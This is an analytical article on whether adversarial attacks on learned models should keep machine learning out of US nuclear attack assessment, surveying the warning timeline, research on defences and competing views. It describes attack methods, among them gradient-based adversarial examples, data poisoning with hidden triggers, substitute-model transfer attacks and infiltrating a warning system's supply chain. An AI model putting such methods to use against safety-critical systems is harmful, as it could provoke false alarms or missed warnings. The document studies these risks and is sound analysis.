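# Does adversarial vulnerability disqualify machine learning from nuclear warning? The disagreement among analysts

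## How does nuclear warning work, and what could machine learning do in it?

Nuclear warning is the part of a nuclear-armed state's defences that detects a possible missile attack and reports it to national leaders. It consists of sensors, software and the people who run them. Within nuclear warning, attack assessment is the judgement of whether an attack is real, how large it is and where the missiles will land. Both belong to a wider system, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which also carries orders to the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of about 250 separate US NC3 systems on the ground, in aircraft and in space. The Pentagon is replacing many of them.

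The new software could include learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from handwritten rules. Such models can sort sensor data faster than people can. They also have a known weakness called adversarial vulnerability, which means that an opponent can cause errors by choosing inputs that mislead the model or by corrupting its training data. Some analysts think this weakness is reason enough to keep learned models out of attack assessment. Others regard it as an engineering risk that armed forces can manage with testing, layered sensors and rapid updates. They compare it to electronic warfare, in which opponents have long jammed and deceived each other's radars and radios while protecting their own. Still others would allow learned models in some warning tasks if developers met stated safeguards.

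### From launch to decision

Missile flight times limit the time available for nuclear warning. A missile from the opposite side of the planet takes 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine on forward patrol takes 15, according to Blair (2018) in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*.

Those minutes matter because of an option called launch under attack. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* (2016) defines it as launching American intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after enemy missiles have taken off but before they strike. ICBMs sit in silos and cannot move. According to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023), the United States adopted the posture in 1979 because it feared that a surprise Soviet strike would destroy the silos and command posts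 together. Satellites had made launch under attack practical. The first warning radars gave about 15 minutes' notice, and the infrared satellites of the early 1970s added to that, according to the National Security Archive.

A warning today begins with those satellites' successors, which detect the heat of a rocket's engines almost at once. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025) describes what happens next. Ground stations process the data and send it to three command centres: NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attack on North America; Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Crews at NORAD and STRATCOM tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. If confidence is high enough, officers convene an emergency conference and bring in increasingly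 senior people until the president joins. In a sudden mass attack, they would probably call the president immediately.

Meanwhile the missiles come within range of five ground radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. The radar tracks show whether objects are really approaching and give a better estimate of where they will land. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the call becomes a formal decision conference, and the Pentagon centre turns any order into a coded message for the launch crews.

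For an ICBM with a 30-minute flight, the published estimates give roughly this timetable:

| Time after launch | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Satellites register the heat of the engines | Knight-Boyle |
| A few minutes | Crews give a first statement of confidence; officers may notify the president | Knight-Boyle |
| About 10 minutes | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight | Knight-Boyle |
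| After notification | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president, perhaps in 30 seconds; the president may have six minutes or less to decide | Blair |
| About 25 minutes | Last useful moment for an order, if launching takes five minutes | Falcone and colleagues |
| About 30 minutes | Warheads arrive | Blair |

These figures come from outside analysts, who do not all agree. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, allows two minutes for launching ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles, which leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes, respectively, for warning, command and decision together. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) put the president's share at less than ten minutes. If an incoming submarine missile has a 15-minute flight and it takes five minutes to launch a response, ten minutes remain for everything from the first heat signal to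 the president's decision.

Radar data matters because of a practice called dual phenomenology, in which crews confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, usually infrared satellites and radar. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may trigger an infrared detector, but it should leave no track on a radar. Two satellites watching the same plume from different angles locate it better than one, but they do not meet the standard because both measure heat.

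It is unclear how strictly the practice binds anyone. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the American system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Knight-Boyle describes a looser system, in which the president may hear of a possible attack within minutes and could order a launch before any radar data arrives. The two accounts are compatible if the two-sensor rule limits how confident the crews may be but not what a president may do, but the current procedures are secret. Either way, radar cannot check the infrared data for several minutes of an ICBM attack. This leaves open whether two kinds of sensor would stop a deliberate deceiver.

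Analysts also disagree about how much time pressure a president would face. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) point out that successive administrations have kept launch under attack as an option while making it policy not to rely on it. They also note that a president can always wait, and that crews identified every past false warning before it reached a presidential decision. Blair thought habit was stronger than policy. By his account, exercises still rehearse "jamming" the president, which means pressing for a quick order to retaliate. The closer he was to being right, the less chance anyone would have to question a wrong output from a machine.

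### What the software does now, and what a learned model could do

Software already handles much of this chain. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024), citing a 2023 study from the Center for Naval Analyses, describes existing missile-warning systems as rule-based. Rule-based software follows explicit instructions from its developers. For example, it might raise an alert if a heat source exceeds a set brightness and moves as a ballistic missile would. Saltini and colleagues describe preset thresholds of this kind. An engineer can read such a rule, test it at its limits and explain afterwards why it triggered an alert. However, writing and updating the rules takes labour, and the software cannot handle a situation that nobody foresaw.

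To build a learned model, developers instead collect many recorded examples and label each one as, say, an ICBM launch, a space launch or a forest fire. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels, and the developers apply the finished model to new data. Its output is probabilistic. It is hard to work out from the parameters why the model produced a particular output, and the largest models have billions of parameters.

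Hruby and Miller (2021) point out in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that a learned model, given enough data, usually covers many more conditions than a set of rules. But data for nuclear warning are scarce. There are recordings of missile launches but none of a nuclear missile attack, and few of new or seldom-tested missiles. Developers would have to fill the gaps with simulations, which would depend on intelligence about foreign missiles. Falcone and colleagues warn that a model trained too closely on known Russian and Chinese missiles could misclassify a new North Korean one.

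A learned model might be used at five points in the warning chain. The earliest is the filtering of sensor noise, a stage that a 2011 STRATCOM instruction calls detection. The instruction, which Hayes (2026) examines in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, lists the aurora, solar glare and interference among the things that crews must tell apart from a launch. A model trained on years of infrared recordings could discard these signals automatically. The next stage, discrimination, separates events that threaten American interests from those that do not. Here a model could classify a launch as that of an ICBM, a shorter-range missile or a satellite going into orbit.

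A model could also predict the trajectory. Ordinary physics does this well for a warhead that coasts after the missile's engines stop, so a learned model would add more for weapons that manoeuvre. The fourth place is sensor fusion, which combines reports from satellites, radars and other sources into one assessment. Saltini and colleagues expect AI there to reduce false alarms and speed up confirmation. Finally, a language model could summarise the situation for the leaders on the conference call, or suggest courses of action.

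The harm from a mistake would differ among the five uses. A noise filter could discard a real launch before anyone has looked at the data. Crews can check a classifier's label against the raw data if they still have access to it. A fusion model receives both the satellite and the radar reports, so a single error in it could undermine the comparison that dual phenomenology depends on. A bad summary reaches the president directly, when the least time remains.

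### Errors, and how an opponent could cause them

A false positive is a report of an attack that is not happening, and a false negative is a failure to report a real one. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) expect that heavier reliance on AI in NC3 may raise the risk of both.

At worst, a false positive leads to a nuclear strike on a country that has not attacked, and that country then retaliates. After a false negative, the United States could lose its silo-based missiles, and perhaps its president and command centres, before it responded. It could probably still retaliate, since Chambers and colleagues judge submarines on patrol to be highly survivable. Falcone and colleagues associate the two errors with different adversaries. A major nuclear power would want to hide real missiles to shorten Washington's time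 to respond, while a weaker state or a terrorist group would be more likely to fake an attack in the hope of starting a war between others.

A more sensitive detector misses fewer launches but raises more false alarms, and no setting eliminates both errors. STRATCOM's instruction states that crews can adjust this balance but that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". It sets the balance differently for two missions that use the same satellites. Shorter-range missiles aimed at forces overseas arrive so quickly that regional commanders accept more false reports to get warnings faster. In peacetime, an operator on the regional mission must take two separate actions to release a warning message, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce that to one. Strategic warning to the president, by contrast, has to be "unambiguous". Hayes finds this word throughout the instruction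 and thinks it is close to delusional as a description of real information.

The volume of launches makes the strategic standard hard to meet. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, and hundreds in a day during recent wars. Suppose a classifier mistook one harmless launch in 10,000 for an attack on North America, a rate invented for illustration. It would produce a false alarm about every 500 days at 20 launches a day, and about every month at 300 a day. Crews and radars are there to catch such errors. But the calculation covers only accidental errors, and an opponent who can choose the input could try to cause one deliberately.

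An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a learned model misclassifies it, often in a way that a person would not notice. In the usual demonstration, researchers change a photograph's pixels in a calculated pattern, by amounts too small to see, and the model mislabels the picture. In symbols, the model turns an input *x* into a score *f*(*x*) and reports an attack if the score passes a threshold. The adversary searches for a small change *δ* that puts *f*(*x* + *δ*) on the other side of the threshold. A hypothetical equivalent in missile warning would be a rocket whose engine burn an adversary had adjusted so that a classifier labelled it a satellite launch.

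Data poisoning happens earlier, while developers are assembling the training data. An intruder might add mislabelled recordings to the archive, so that the finished model treats launches with some rare feature as solar glare. The model could pass its ordinary tests and fail only when the feature appeared. Hruby and Miller note that such tampering is often hard to detect until the model has made a mistake.

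Sensor spoofing means feeding a sensor a false physical signal. A transmitter that records a radar's pulse and sends it back after a delay can put an object on the screen where the sky is empty. The operator sees the object, and so does any software, rule-based or learned. (Authors use the word loosely. Hruby and Miller write of "spoofing" when they mean adversarial examples, and Falcone and colleagues when they mean false data that an intruder injects into the warning computers.)

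Much of the argument over machine learning depends on distinguishing sensor spoofing, poisoning and adversarial examples. Sensor spoofing also works against the old rule-based software, so it is no reason to prefer that software, and militaries have decades of practice against it. Poisoning needs a training set, which rule-based software does not have, and defending against it means guarding archives and suppliers years before any crisis. Adversarial examples are the most difficult of the three for a warning system, because they can succeed even when the sensor works perfectly and the archive is clean. An analyst who groups all three as "AI vulnerabilities" has not yet shown that removing the learned model would make warning safer.

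### What is publicly known

The main official statement about AI in American NC3 came from General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, in written testimony to the Senate in March 2025. Saltini and colleagues report that it was the command's first annual posture statement with a section on NC3 and AI. Cotton called AI "central" to modernising NC3, for collecting and processing data, sharing information with allies and supporting decisions. He stressed that human judgement would remain the final authority on nuclear use. The purposes he listed do not establish whether a learned model classifies launches today.

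Saltini and colleagues go further and think it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated. They cite, among other evidence, arrangements by OpenAI and Anthropic with the American nuclear-weapons establishment to test their language models. This is weak evidence about missile warning, because the laboratories involved do research and do not operate the warning network. Saltini and colleagues also expect a new Navy data link to include AI, although its manufacturer, BAE Systems, does not mention AI in describing it. They acknowledge that much of NC3 is classified and that they have "connected the dots" from public documents.

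SIPRI's September 2024 survey lists more definite projects. The Pentagon was examining how AI could help missile defences track cruise and hypersonic missiles and analyse data from sensors in low orbit, and it had reportedly paid for AI to improve threat detection across the Missile Defense Agency. Russia was reportedly developing an AI control capability for its S-500 air-defence system. India planned 50 surveillance satellites with AI on board and was investigating deep learning, the dominant form of machine learning, for radar. The American company Rhombus Power said it had alerted government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches. SIPRI cautioned that none of the military AI work it listed amounted to a fully operational advanced capability.

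These projects are mostly in missile defence and surveillance, and none is in attack assessment. But missile defence and nuclear warning share some radars. Under STRATCOM's 2011 instruction, the upgraded radars in Greenland, California and Britain have two equal missions, warning of an attack on North America and supplying tracks to the missile-defence system. If engineers installed a learned model in one of these radars for missile defence, it could therefore alter the data that nuclear warning depends on, without anyone having decided to use machine learning in nuclear warning.

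Secrecy prevents a firmer account. SIPRI calls the available information on plans and practices "severely limited", and that holds for the United States too. STRATCOM released its instruction in 2018, seven years after issuing it, and blacked out the ten measures it uses to grade regional missile warning. A newer version may have replaced it since. Hayes only assumes that AI applications now supplement the system. He also could not find a current public figure for how many events the crews detect and dismiss each day. Without one, an outsider cannot tell how often the present rule-based software is wrong, or whether a learned model would do better.

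## Why do some analysts want learned models kept out of attack assessment?

The case for keeping learned models out of attack assessment does not depend on how often they would err by accident, because it concerns errors that an opponent would cause on purpose. No author lays the case out step by step, but the published studies supply four premises and a conclusion:

1. An opponent can make a learned classifier err by choosing the inputs it receives.
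2. No known defence gives assurance against attacks that nobody has yet devised.
3. Nuclear-armed opponents have the means to devise such attacks, and sometimes a motive.
4. A single error in attack assessment could be irreversible.

Therefore, states should keep learned models out of attack assessment.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about defences, but its conclusion does not follow from the four premises without a further assumption about the software that would assess attacks instead.

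### Who prescribes exclusion, and who only warns

Avin and Amadae (2019) make the clearest call for exclusion in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*. They begin with the requirement that nuclear deterrence's computers always let authorised people detect an attack and respond to it, and never let unauthorised people launch. Any system whose failure would break either condition needs the highest level of protection, including surveillance systems as well as launch controls.

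Computer security has standard ways of providing such protection. Developers test software before deployment and can prove that some parts of the code are free of certain kinds of flaw. They also reduce the "attack surface", the points where an outsider can interact with the system, by cutting functions, restricting inputs or disconnecting the machine from networks. Avin and Amadae doubt that these practices carry over to learned models. Developers can inspect the training algorithm, but they cannot inspect the learned behaviour as closely as handwritten rules. They also cannot restrict the inputs very far, because a warning model has to process whatever its sensors detect, and the opponent controls part of that. Adversarial examples add a new kind of flaw, for which Avin and Amadae knew of no robust solution in 2019.

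Avin and Amadae conclude that states should avoid machine learning in NC3 and in the surveillance systems that support it, and should write this into their procurement rules. Their table of recommended measures lists "No autonomy; no ML" for NC3, for nuclear surveillance, and for decision procedures, which include crisis assessment. For conventional surveillance they ask only for a cost-benefit analysis and a risk assessment, unless the same system also serves nuclear forces, in which case they would treat it as nuclear. By that standard, the ban would also cover the early-warning radars that double as missile-defence radars. They would still let machine learning monitor infrastructure and supply chains for signs of an attack. They also write that machine learning "currently" cannot enter the systems under the ban without new vulnerabilities, so better defences could in principle end the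 ban.

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports on three workshops that the RAND Corporation held in 2017 with specialists in nuclear security and AI. It sorts the participants' views of AI up to 2040 into three camps. "Complacents" thought that the tasks that could upset the nuclear balance were too hard for AI. "Alarmists" thought that AI might manage some of these tasks but should have no part in nuclear war. "Subversionists" focused on an adversary's ability to trick the AI.

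The exclusion argument combines the Subversionists' premise with the Alarmists' conclusion, but workshop participants did not always hold both. Some Alarmists had worked on earlier algorithms of this kind and distrusted them because they performed badly and could not weigh the emotional and ethical sides of a decision. Subversionists could reach opposite conclusions. If a country can fool the software that hunts for its mobile missiles, it can be more confident that they would survive a first strike, which makes war less likely. Geist and Lohn warn about subversion, but they call for rigorous testing, including by people who play the adversary, rather than exclusion. In a shorter article, *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (2018), Lohn and Geist add that much work remains before anyone can or should rely on machines to help avoid a nuclear war. There they mean software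 that advises strategists, not software that reads sensors.

In *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, Tamburrini (2023) responds to a 2021 recommendation by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that AI assist with early warning, launch detection and sensor fusion. He argues that deep neural networks have inherent weaknesses that the commission's proposal does not resolve. But he asks for a thorough critical assessment of the proposal rather than a ban.

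A more recent commentary, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), argues that no government is likely to hand launch decisions to a machine. Its main reason is political, since leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives. It also cites technical barriers, including a lack of training data and poor adversarial robustness (resistance to manipulated inputs). The commentary does not discuss software that classifies sensor data, and it regards measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons as largely symbolic. It therefore supports the premise that defences against manipulated inputs are weak, but not a policy of excluding learned models from attack assessment.

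### Can an opponent make a classifier err?

The evidence for this premise is very strong in general but thin for missile warning. The current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard survey of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) describes successful attacks on models that process images (including infrared and radar images), speech, video, text, network traffic and malware. Attackers do best when they have a full copy of the model, but they can also succeed by observing its answers to trial inputs, typically fewer than 1,000.

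Some attacks work on physical objects as well as digital files. Tamburrini cites researchers who used a low-cost projector to make an AI system read a stop sign as a 30-mph speed limit. The projector changed the lighting on the sign so slightly that people would hardly notice. Real attackers often need only simpler methods. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which fraudsters had made by cropping, masking or blurring pictures, without mathematical optimisation.

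A missile launch is harder to manipulate than a photograph. An attacker can set each pixel of a photograph at will, but a rocket has to obey physics and still reach its target. NIST describes a similar difficulty in computer security, where methods borrowed from image attacks produced network traffic that could not exist. Researchers then built methods that respected the constraints of real traffic, and those worked. For nuclear warning, Geist and Lohn imagine an adversary finding a pattern of launches and trajectories that the AI would judge safe while missiles are on their way. They say this is possible in principle, and that the extent of the vulnerabilities needs more research.

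Launch classifiers can probably be fooled, like other kinds of classifiers. But the premise that an opponent can cause errors doesn't establish how often an attempt would succeed or what resources it would take.

### How good are the defences?

Most proposed defences against adversarial examples have failed. NIST cites one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 published defences with attacks tailored to each. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a retest of more than 50 defended models found that most of the original evaluations had overstated robustness by more than ten percentage points.

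False claims that a model is robust usually result from weak tests. An attacker typically searches for a harmful change by following the gradient, the direction in which the model's error grows fastest. Some defences only hide the gradient, so the standard attack fails even though the model is as vulnerable as before. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark for breaking such defences, identifies this as the most common reason for false claims of robustness. The attacks that researchers use for testing also have flaws, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that these may invalidate any guarantee based on the tests.

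NIST judges that three kinds of defence have held up. One is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model while they train it and teach it the right answers. They choose the parameters that minimise the average of max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), where *f* is the model, *x* is an input, *y* is its correct label, *L* measures how wrong the model's output is, and the maximum is taken over every change *δ* up to a size limit *ε*. This doesn't guarantee that the model will resist attack, because the developers' search may miss the worst change.

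Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee for some inputs. The software adds random noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and reports the most common answer. A small change by an opponent can only slightly affect how often each answer appears, so developers can sometimes calculate a size below which no change can alter the result. The third defence, formal verification, uses mathematics to prove that no change within a given range affects the output, but it is slow and does not yet scale to large models.

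These last two methods show that the second premise is too sweeping, because their proofs hold against every attack within the limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet. But the proofs do not cover larger changes, and the limit can be small. In one standard image benchmark, the attacker may shift each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps. A state preparing a first strike would have no reason to stay within such a small limit, since it could change the timing, the number of missiles, the engine burn or the decoys. A better premise would be that no known defence gives assurance across the range of things an opponent could do to a launch, which is harder to dispute and still enough for the argument.

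Even within these small limits, models perform poorly. The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, classifies 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly but only 75.28% under attack, according to Bunzel (2026) in *VanillaBench*. On ImageNet, a harder benchmark with 1,000 categories, four leading robust classifiers get 71 to 80% of ordinary pictures right and 42 to 62% under attack, according to Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. A launch classifier would have fewer categories and different sensors, so these percentages should not be applied to nuclear warning. But models remain this vulnerable on a simplified problem after a decade of work.

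Reznik and colleagues then went outside the usual limits. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two robust classifiers would confidently label differently, for example one as a military plane and the other as a race car. The search needed only the classifiers' outputs. The researchers produced 1,008 such pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time, while each classifier predicted it about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

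The coin-toss figure exaggerates how poorly the models match human judgment. The two classifiers always disagree with each other, so on every picture exactly one of them must match the person's answer, and their average agreement has to be near 50%. A fairer test involved 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with the participants 67.3% of the time, while the participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap still matters for nuclear warning because training a model to withstand small changes does not make it classify objects as people do. An opponent who looks beyond small changes can therefore find inputs that people classify fairly consistently and the model gets wrong.

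NIST reports a proof that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, so software may not be able to recognise that it is under attack and pass the case to a person. NIST also notes that the algorithms in wide use have no security proofs like those in cryptography. Developers adopt most defences because they seem to work in practice, and a new attack may break them.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness to small changes in the input remains largely unsolved and that language models have made matters worse. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, and a computer can search for the worst case automatically. With a language model, there is often no exact definition of a wrong answer and no natural limit on what the attacker may write, and people still find better attacks than automated methods do. If they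 are right, a model that classifies launches would be easier to test than one that summarises the situation for the president.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack than older ones in average cases, as those with the opposing view argue, but they see little improvement in the worst case. The worst case matters most in nuclear warning because the opponent would choose it, whereas the average matters more for most commercial products.

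They also discuss the reply that several imperfect safeguards together may reduce the risk enough. They object that outsiders cannot rigorously test a complex and secret system. The objection would apply fully to nuclear warning, because independent researchers exposed most of the failed defences after their publication, and nobody could publish the defences of a missile-warning model.

Attackers are also gaining tools. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an AI agent broke 18 of 24 defences that researchers had simplified into exercises, but only 9 of 51 defences in their original, messier code. Those results date from March 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since. Automation also helps defenders, who can run the same agent against a model before deploying it. It favours attackers only because they need to find one serious weakness, while defenders have to find them all.

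### What robustness costs in accuracy

A government that accepts the imperfect defences and uses the most robust model available will usually get more mistakes on ordinary inputs. One explanation in the research is that standard models rely on patterns that predict the label well but that people would not notice and an attacker can easily alter. Adversarial training reduces the model's reliance on those patterns, which makes it harder to fool but also loses some useful information. NIST calls the trade-off inherent and advises organisations to decide whether they need robustness or accuracy more.

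Papers on robust models usually report how accurate the model is on ordinary pictures, but not how accurate it would have been without the robustness training. Bunzel therefore compared 186 robust models, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. On ImageNet, where every comparison used the same design, the average loss was 8.5 points. In two cases, however, the robust model was more accurate, by 0.4 points. The gap between robust models and the best ordinary models has also narrowed over the years, though in the latest year it was still at least 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNet.

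Small losses in accuracy matter when a system examines many events. On CIFAR-10, ordinary models typically misclassify about 4% of pictures, and robust models of the same design about 12%. Suppose that robustness training also tripled the errors of the launch classifier imagined earlier, which raised one false alarm in 10,000 launches. At 300 launches a day, it would then raise a false alarm about every 11 days instead of every month. This is only an illustration, because the figure for infrared data cannot be predicted from image benchmarks. But a warning command would face the same kind of choice about whether to accept more accidental errors every day in return for protection against a deliberate attack that may never come. Frequent false alarms do further harm if they teach crews to dismiss warnings.

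A commander cannot avoid the trade-off between false positives and false negatives by demanding low rates of both. In a passage on intrusion detection, NIST notes that trying to achieve both at once makes models more susceptible to adversarial attack. Attack assessment also requires low rates of both, with far more at stake.

### Do nuclear opponents have the means and a motive?

A rich and patient state could plausibly carry out such an attack. Avin and Amadae describe how one country might compromise another's nuclear computers. It would search procurement and budget records to learn which systems the other country uses. It might then become a supplier of components, or obtain a copy of the software and examine it for weaknesses. Geist and Lohn point out that an attacker can manipulate a model's inputs without access to the model. The attacker can train a substitute, find inputs that fool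 it and try them on the real target, because different models often make the same mistakes.

Still, an attacker would be in a weaker position than in most published experiments. An attacker who probes a commercial model sees its answers, but each trial against a warning system would require an actual missile launch, and the model's answer would stay inside a classified network. Without a stolen copy, an opponent would have to rely on a substitute model. Russia or China could train one on good recordings of its own missiles, but it would not know exactly what American satellites record or how American developers labelled the data.

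Geist and Lohn consider how a country might come to see a first strike as a real option if it believed it could stop an AI from recognising the attack. This belief would be dangerous even if false, because the attack would already be under way when the trick failed.

The same uncertainty should discourage a careful attacker, which would be staking its survival on a deception it could not rehearse against the real system. American submarines could probably retaliate even if the deception worked. So the premise that adversaries have the means to attack the model holds over the long run, but the motive would mainly be limited to a desperate or overconfident state or, for a false alarm, a third party that wants others to fight. This is enough to justify concern, but not to treat an attack on the model as likely.

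### Would one error be irreversible?

Tamburrini argues that even a rare mistake in early warning may have "existential implications", because a false report of incoming missiles could trigger an unjustified nuclear strike. But a wrong label does irreversible harm only if people act on it, and crews, radars, commanders and the president all stand between the classifier and a launch.

Someone would have to check the model's output, and Tamburrini sees several obstacles to this. People tend to trust a machine over a conflicting human judgement, a habit known as automation bias. The model may also rely on features of the data that mean nothing to a human observer, and it cannot give a causal explanation that an officer could assess. Supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster processing will give leaders more time to decide, but checking the output may use up the time saved.

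Tamburrini's best point is the one about time, but it applies only where the model is used for speed. If a learned model could find launches that the existing rules miss, it might be worth having even if crews took as long as before to confirm them. The danger of a single error also applies to everything else in the chain. Tamburrini recalls the Soviet system that mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles in 1983, decades before deep learning. Because the consequences of an error can be irreversible, attack assessment needs a high standard that every component has to meet.

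### "Cannot be assured" or "more dangerous"?

The four premises support the claim that nobody can guarantee that a learned model will withstand a capable opponent. The conclusion that such models should be kept out of attack assessment also requires that warning be more dangerous with them than without them.

A learned model makes nuclear warning more dangerous if it increases the total chance of a serious error, whether accidental or caused by an opponent. The exclusion argument shows that nobody can put a reliable upper limit on the chance that an opponent causes such an error in a system with a learned model. It does not estimate the chance of an accidental error in that system, or the chance of either kind of error in a system without a learned model.

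Geist and Lohn give reasons to think that the others matter. They suggest that AI could make early warning more reliable, which would put *a*₁ below *a*₀. They also observe that testing a system fully would require imagining every attack an adversary might create. They call this an "impossibly tall order" and add that all deployed military systems face it. If so, *d*₀ has no proven ceiling either, and a rule that excluded every component without a proven ceiling would exclude all missile detection systems.

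A defender of exclusion can reply that learned models lack assurance to a greater degree than rules do because, as Avin and Amadae point out, engineers can examine rules more closely than learned behaviour. Engineers can also repair a faulty rule. Tamburrini writes that there are "no patches available" for manipulated inputs or poisoned data, because the weakness lies in deep learning itself. Developers can retrain a model on a known attack, but they cannot list the attacks that remain.

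This reply is reasonable, but it is a rule about the burden of proof: when an error could be irreversible, anyone proposing new software must show that it is safe, while the existing software can stay without passing the same test. The rule makes most sense if the existing software works tolerably well, and less sense for weapons that software handles badly, such as missiles that manoeuvre in flight, where excluding learned models could mean missing a real attack. Analysts who accept the rule would exclude learned models until researchers can put an upper bound on *d*₁. Those who reject it would want estimates of all four quantities before deciding, and no government has published any of them.

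## Why do other analysts compare the risk to electronic warfare?

Armed forces keep using sensors that opponents know how to deceive. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) apply this reasoning to learned models in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. Their study concerns the search for hidden military equipment and does not discuss nuclear warning, so using it to defend learned models in attack assessment stretches it to a different problem.

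The RAND Corporation finished the research for the Office of the Secretary of Defense in August 2021 and published it on 12 December 2022. Andrew Lohn, one of the seven authors, had also co-written RAND's 2018 warning about subversion. The two reports are compatible, since the later one did some of the research on vulnerabilities that the earlier one had called for, though for a different task.

In the study's scenario, American forces look for a valuable enemy asset using cameras, intercepted communications, and synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along a flight path into a picture. People can look at only a small part of the data, so machine learning models search it, another program combines their findings, and analysts check the models' detections. The enemy can try to hide the asset or to swamp the analysts with decoys. Zhang and colleagues examine only hiding,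 so their attacker always wants a false negative.

### Losing, noticing and adapting

During the Second World War, the Allied and Axis powers kept finding ways to defeat each other's radars and radios, and then ways around those countermeasures. Zhang and colleagues conclude from Alfred Price's history of that contest, *Instruments of Darkness*, that speed mattered most. A side had to recognise quickly that the enemy had beaten one of its devices, withdraw it, and issue a replacement.

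They give no examples, but a well-known one is the foil strips that British bombers dropped over Hamburg in July 1943. The strips filled German radar screens with false echoes, and German forces had to work out what had happened, change their tactics and modify their radars. Militaries kept using radar despite this weakness. If learned models are similar, the decision to use one depends less on whether an opponent can fool it than on how often the opponent succeeds, what resources that takes, and how soon the defender recovers.

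Zhang and colleagues describe the recovery with the "OODA loop", a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the American air force officer John Boyd devised. They put rough times on each stage:

| Stage | What the defender does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Notices that something is fooling the model | Highly variable; depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts |
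| Decide | Develops a software patch, a countermeasure or new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Act | Installs the software | Hours |
| Act | Trains personnel | Weeks |

Once someone notices the attack, the defender might have a corrected model in service within days or weeks. That is fast by military standards, because a software update can do what once required new equipment. But the paper claims only that protecting a model against the specific example the defender has found is often trivial. The attacker can look for another example, just as the wartime engineers did.

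The table has no figure for the first stage, on which all the later stages depend. The authors concede that the defender is at a disadvantage at that stage, because an attack that causes a false negative is meant to go unnoticed. The cycle also assumes that the defender survives the first failure and can learn from it, which is a safer assumption in a search for hidden vehicles than in a nuclear attack.

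### How much does an attacker need to know?

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether secrecy would protect a model. They trained a small neural network on the CIFAR-10 photographs until it classified 73% of them correctly. Then they attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which computes whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the model's error, and shifts every pixel that way in one step. In the notation used earlier, the attacker sets *δ* = *ε* · sign(∇*L*), where ∇*L* is the gradient.

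An attacker without a copy of the target has to calculate the gradient on a substitute model. The researchers repeated the attack with five levels of knowledge:

| What the attacker knows | Target's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| Training data and architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers) | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
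| Neither | 18% |

With ten categories of equal size, random guessing would score 10%. Complete secrecy thus preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy, and the researchers accept that even 18% accuracy would be low enough to disrupt operations. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate an opponent with different sensors, accuracy rose only to 20%. They suggest that the pictures in CIFAR-10 may be so alike that any substitute model ends up resembling the target model, in which case secrecy might help more with other data.

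They also tried two defences. In the first, the defender splits the training data, builds several models and keeps some in reserve in case an enemy steals the one in use. But a model trained on a third of the data is weaker. Three such models scored 10 to 12% under attack, compared with 18% for the full model under the same attack. The second defence scrambles the pixels in a way that the attacker cannot easily copy. This made the attacks much less effective, but it reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures by 20%.

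On their own, these results would strengthen the case for exclusion, since not knowing the model hardly hindered the attacker. But the test let the attacker change every pixel of the picture after the camera had taken it. The study's reassuring conclusion depends on how hard it is to do anything similar from outside the camera.

### From the screen to the desert

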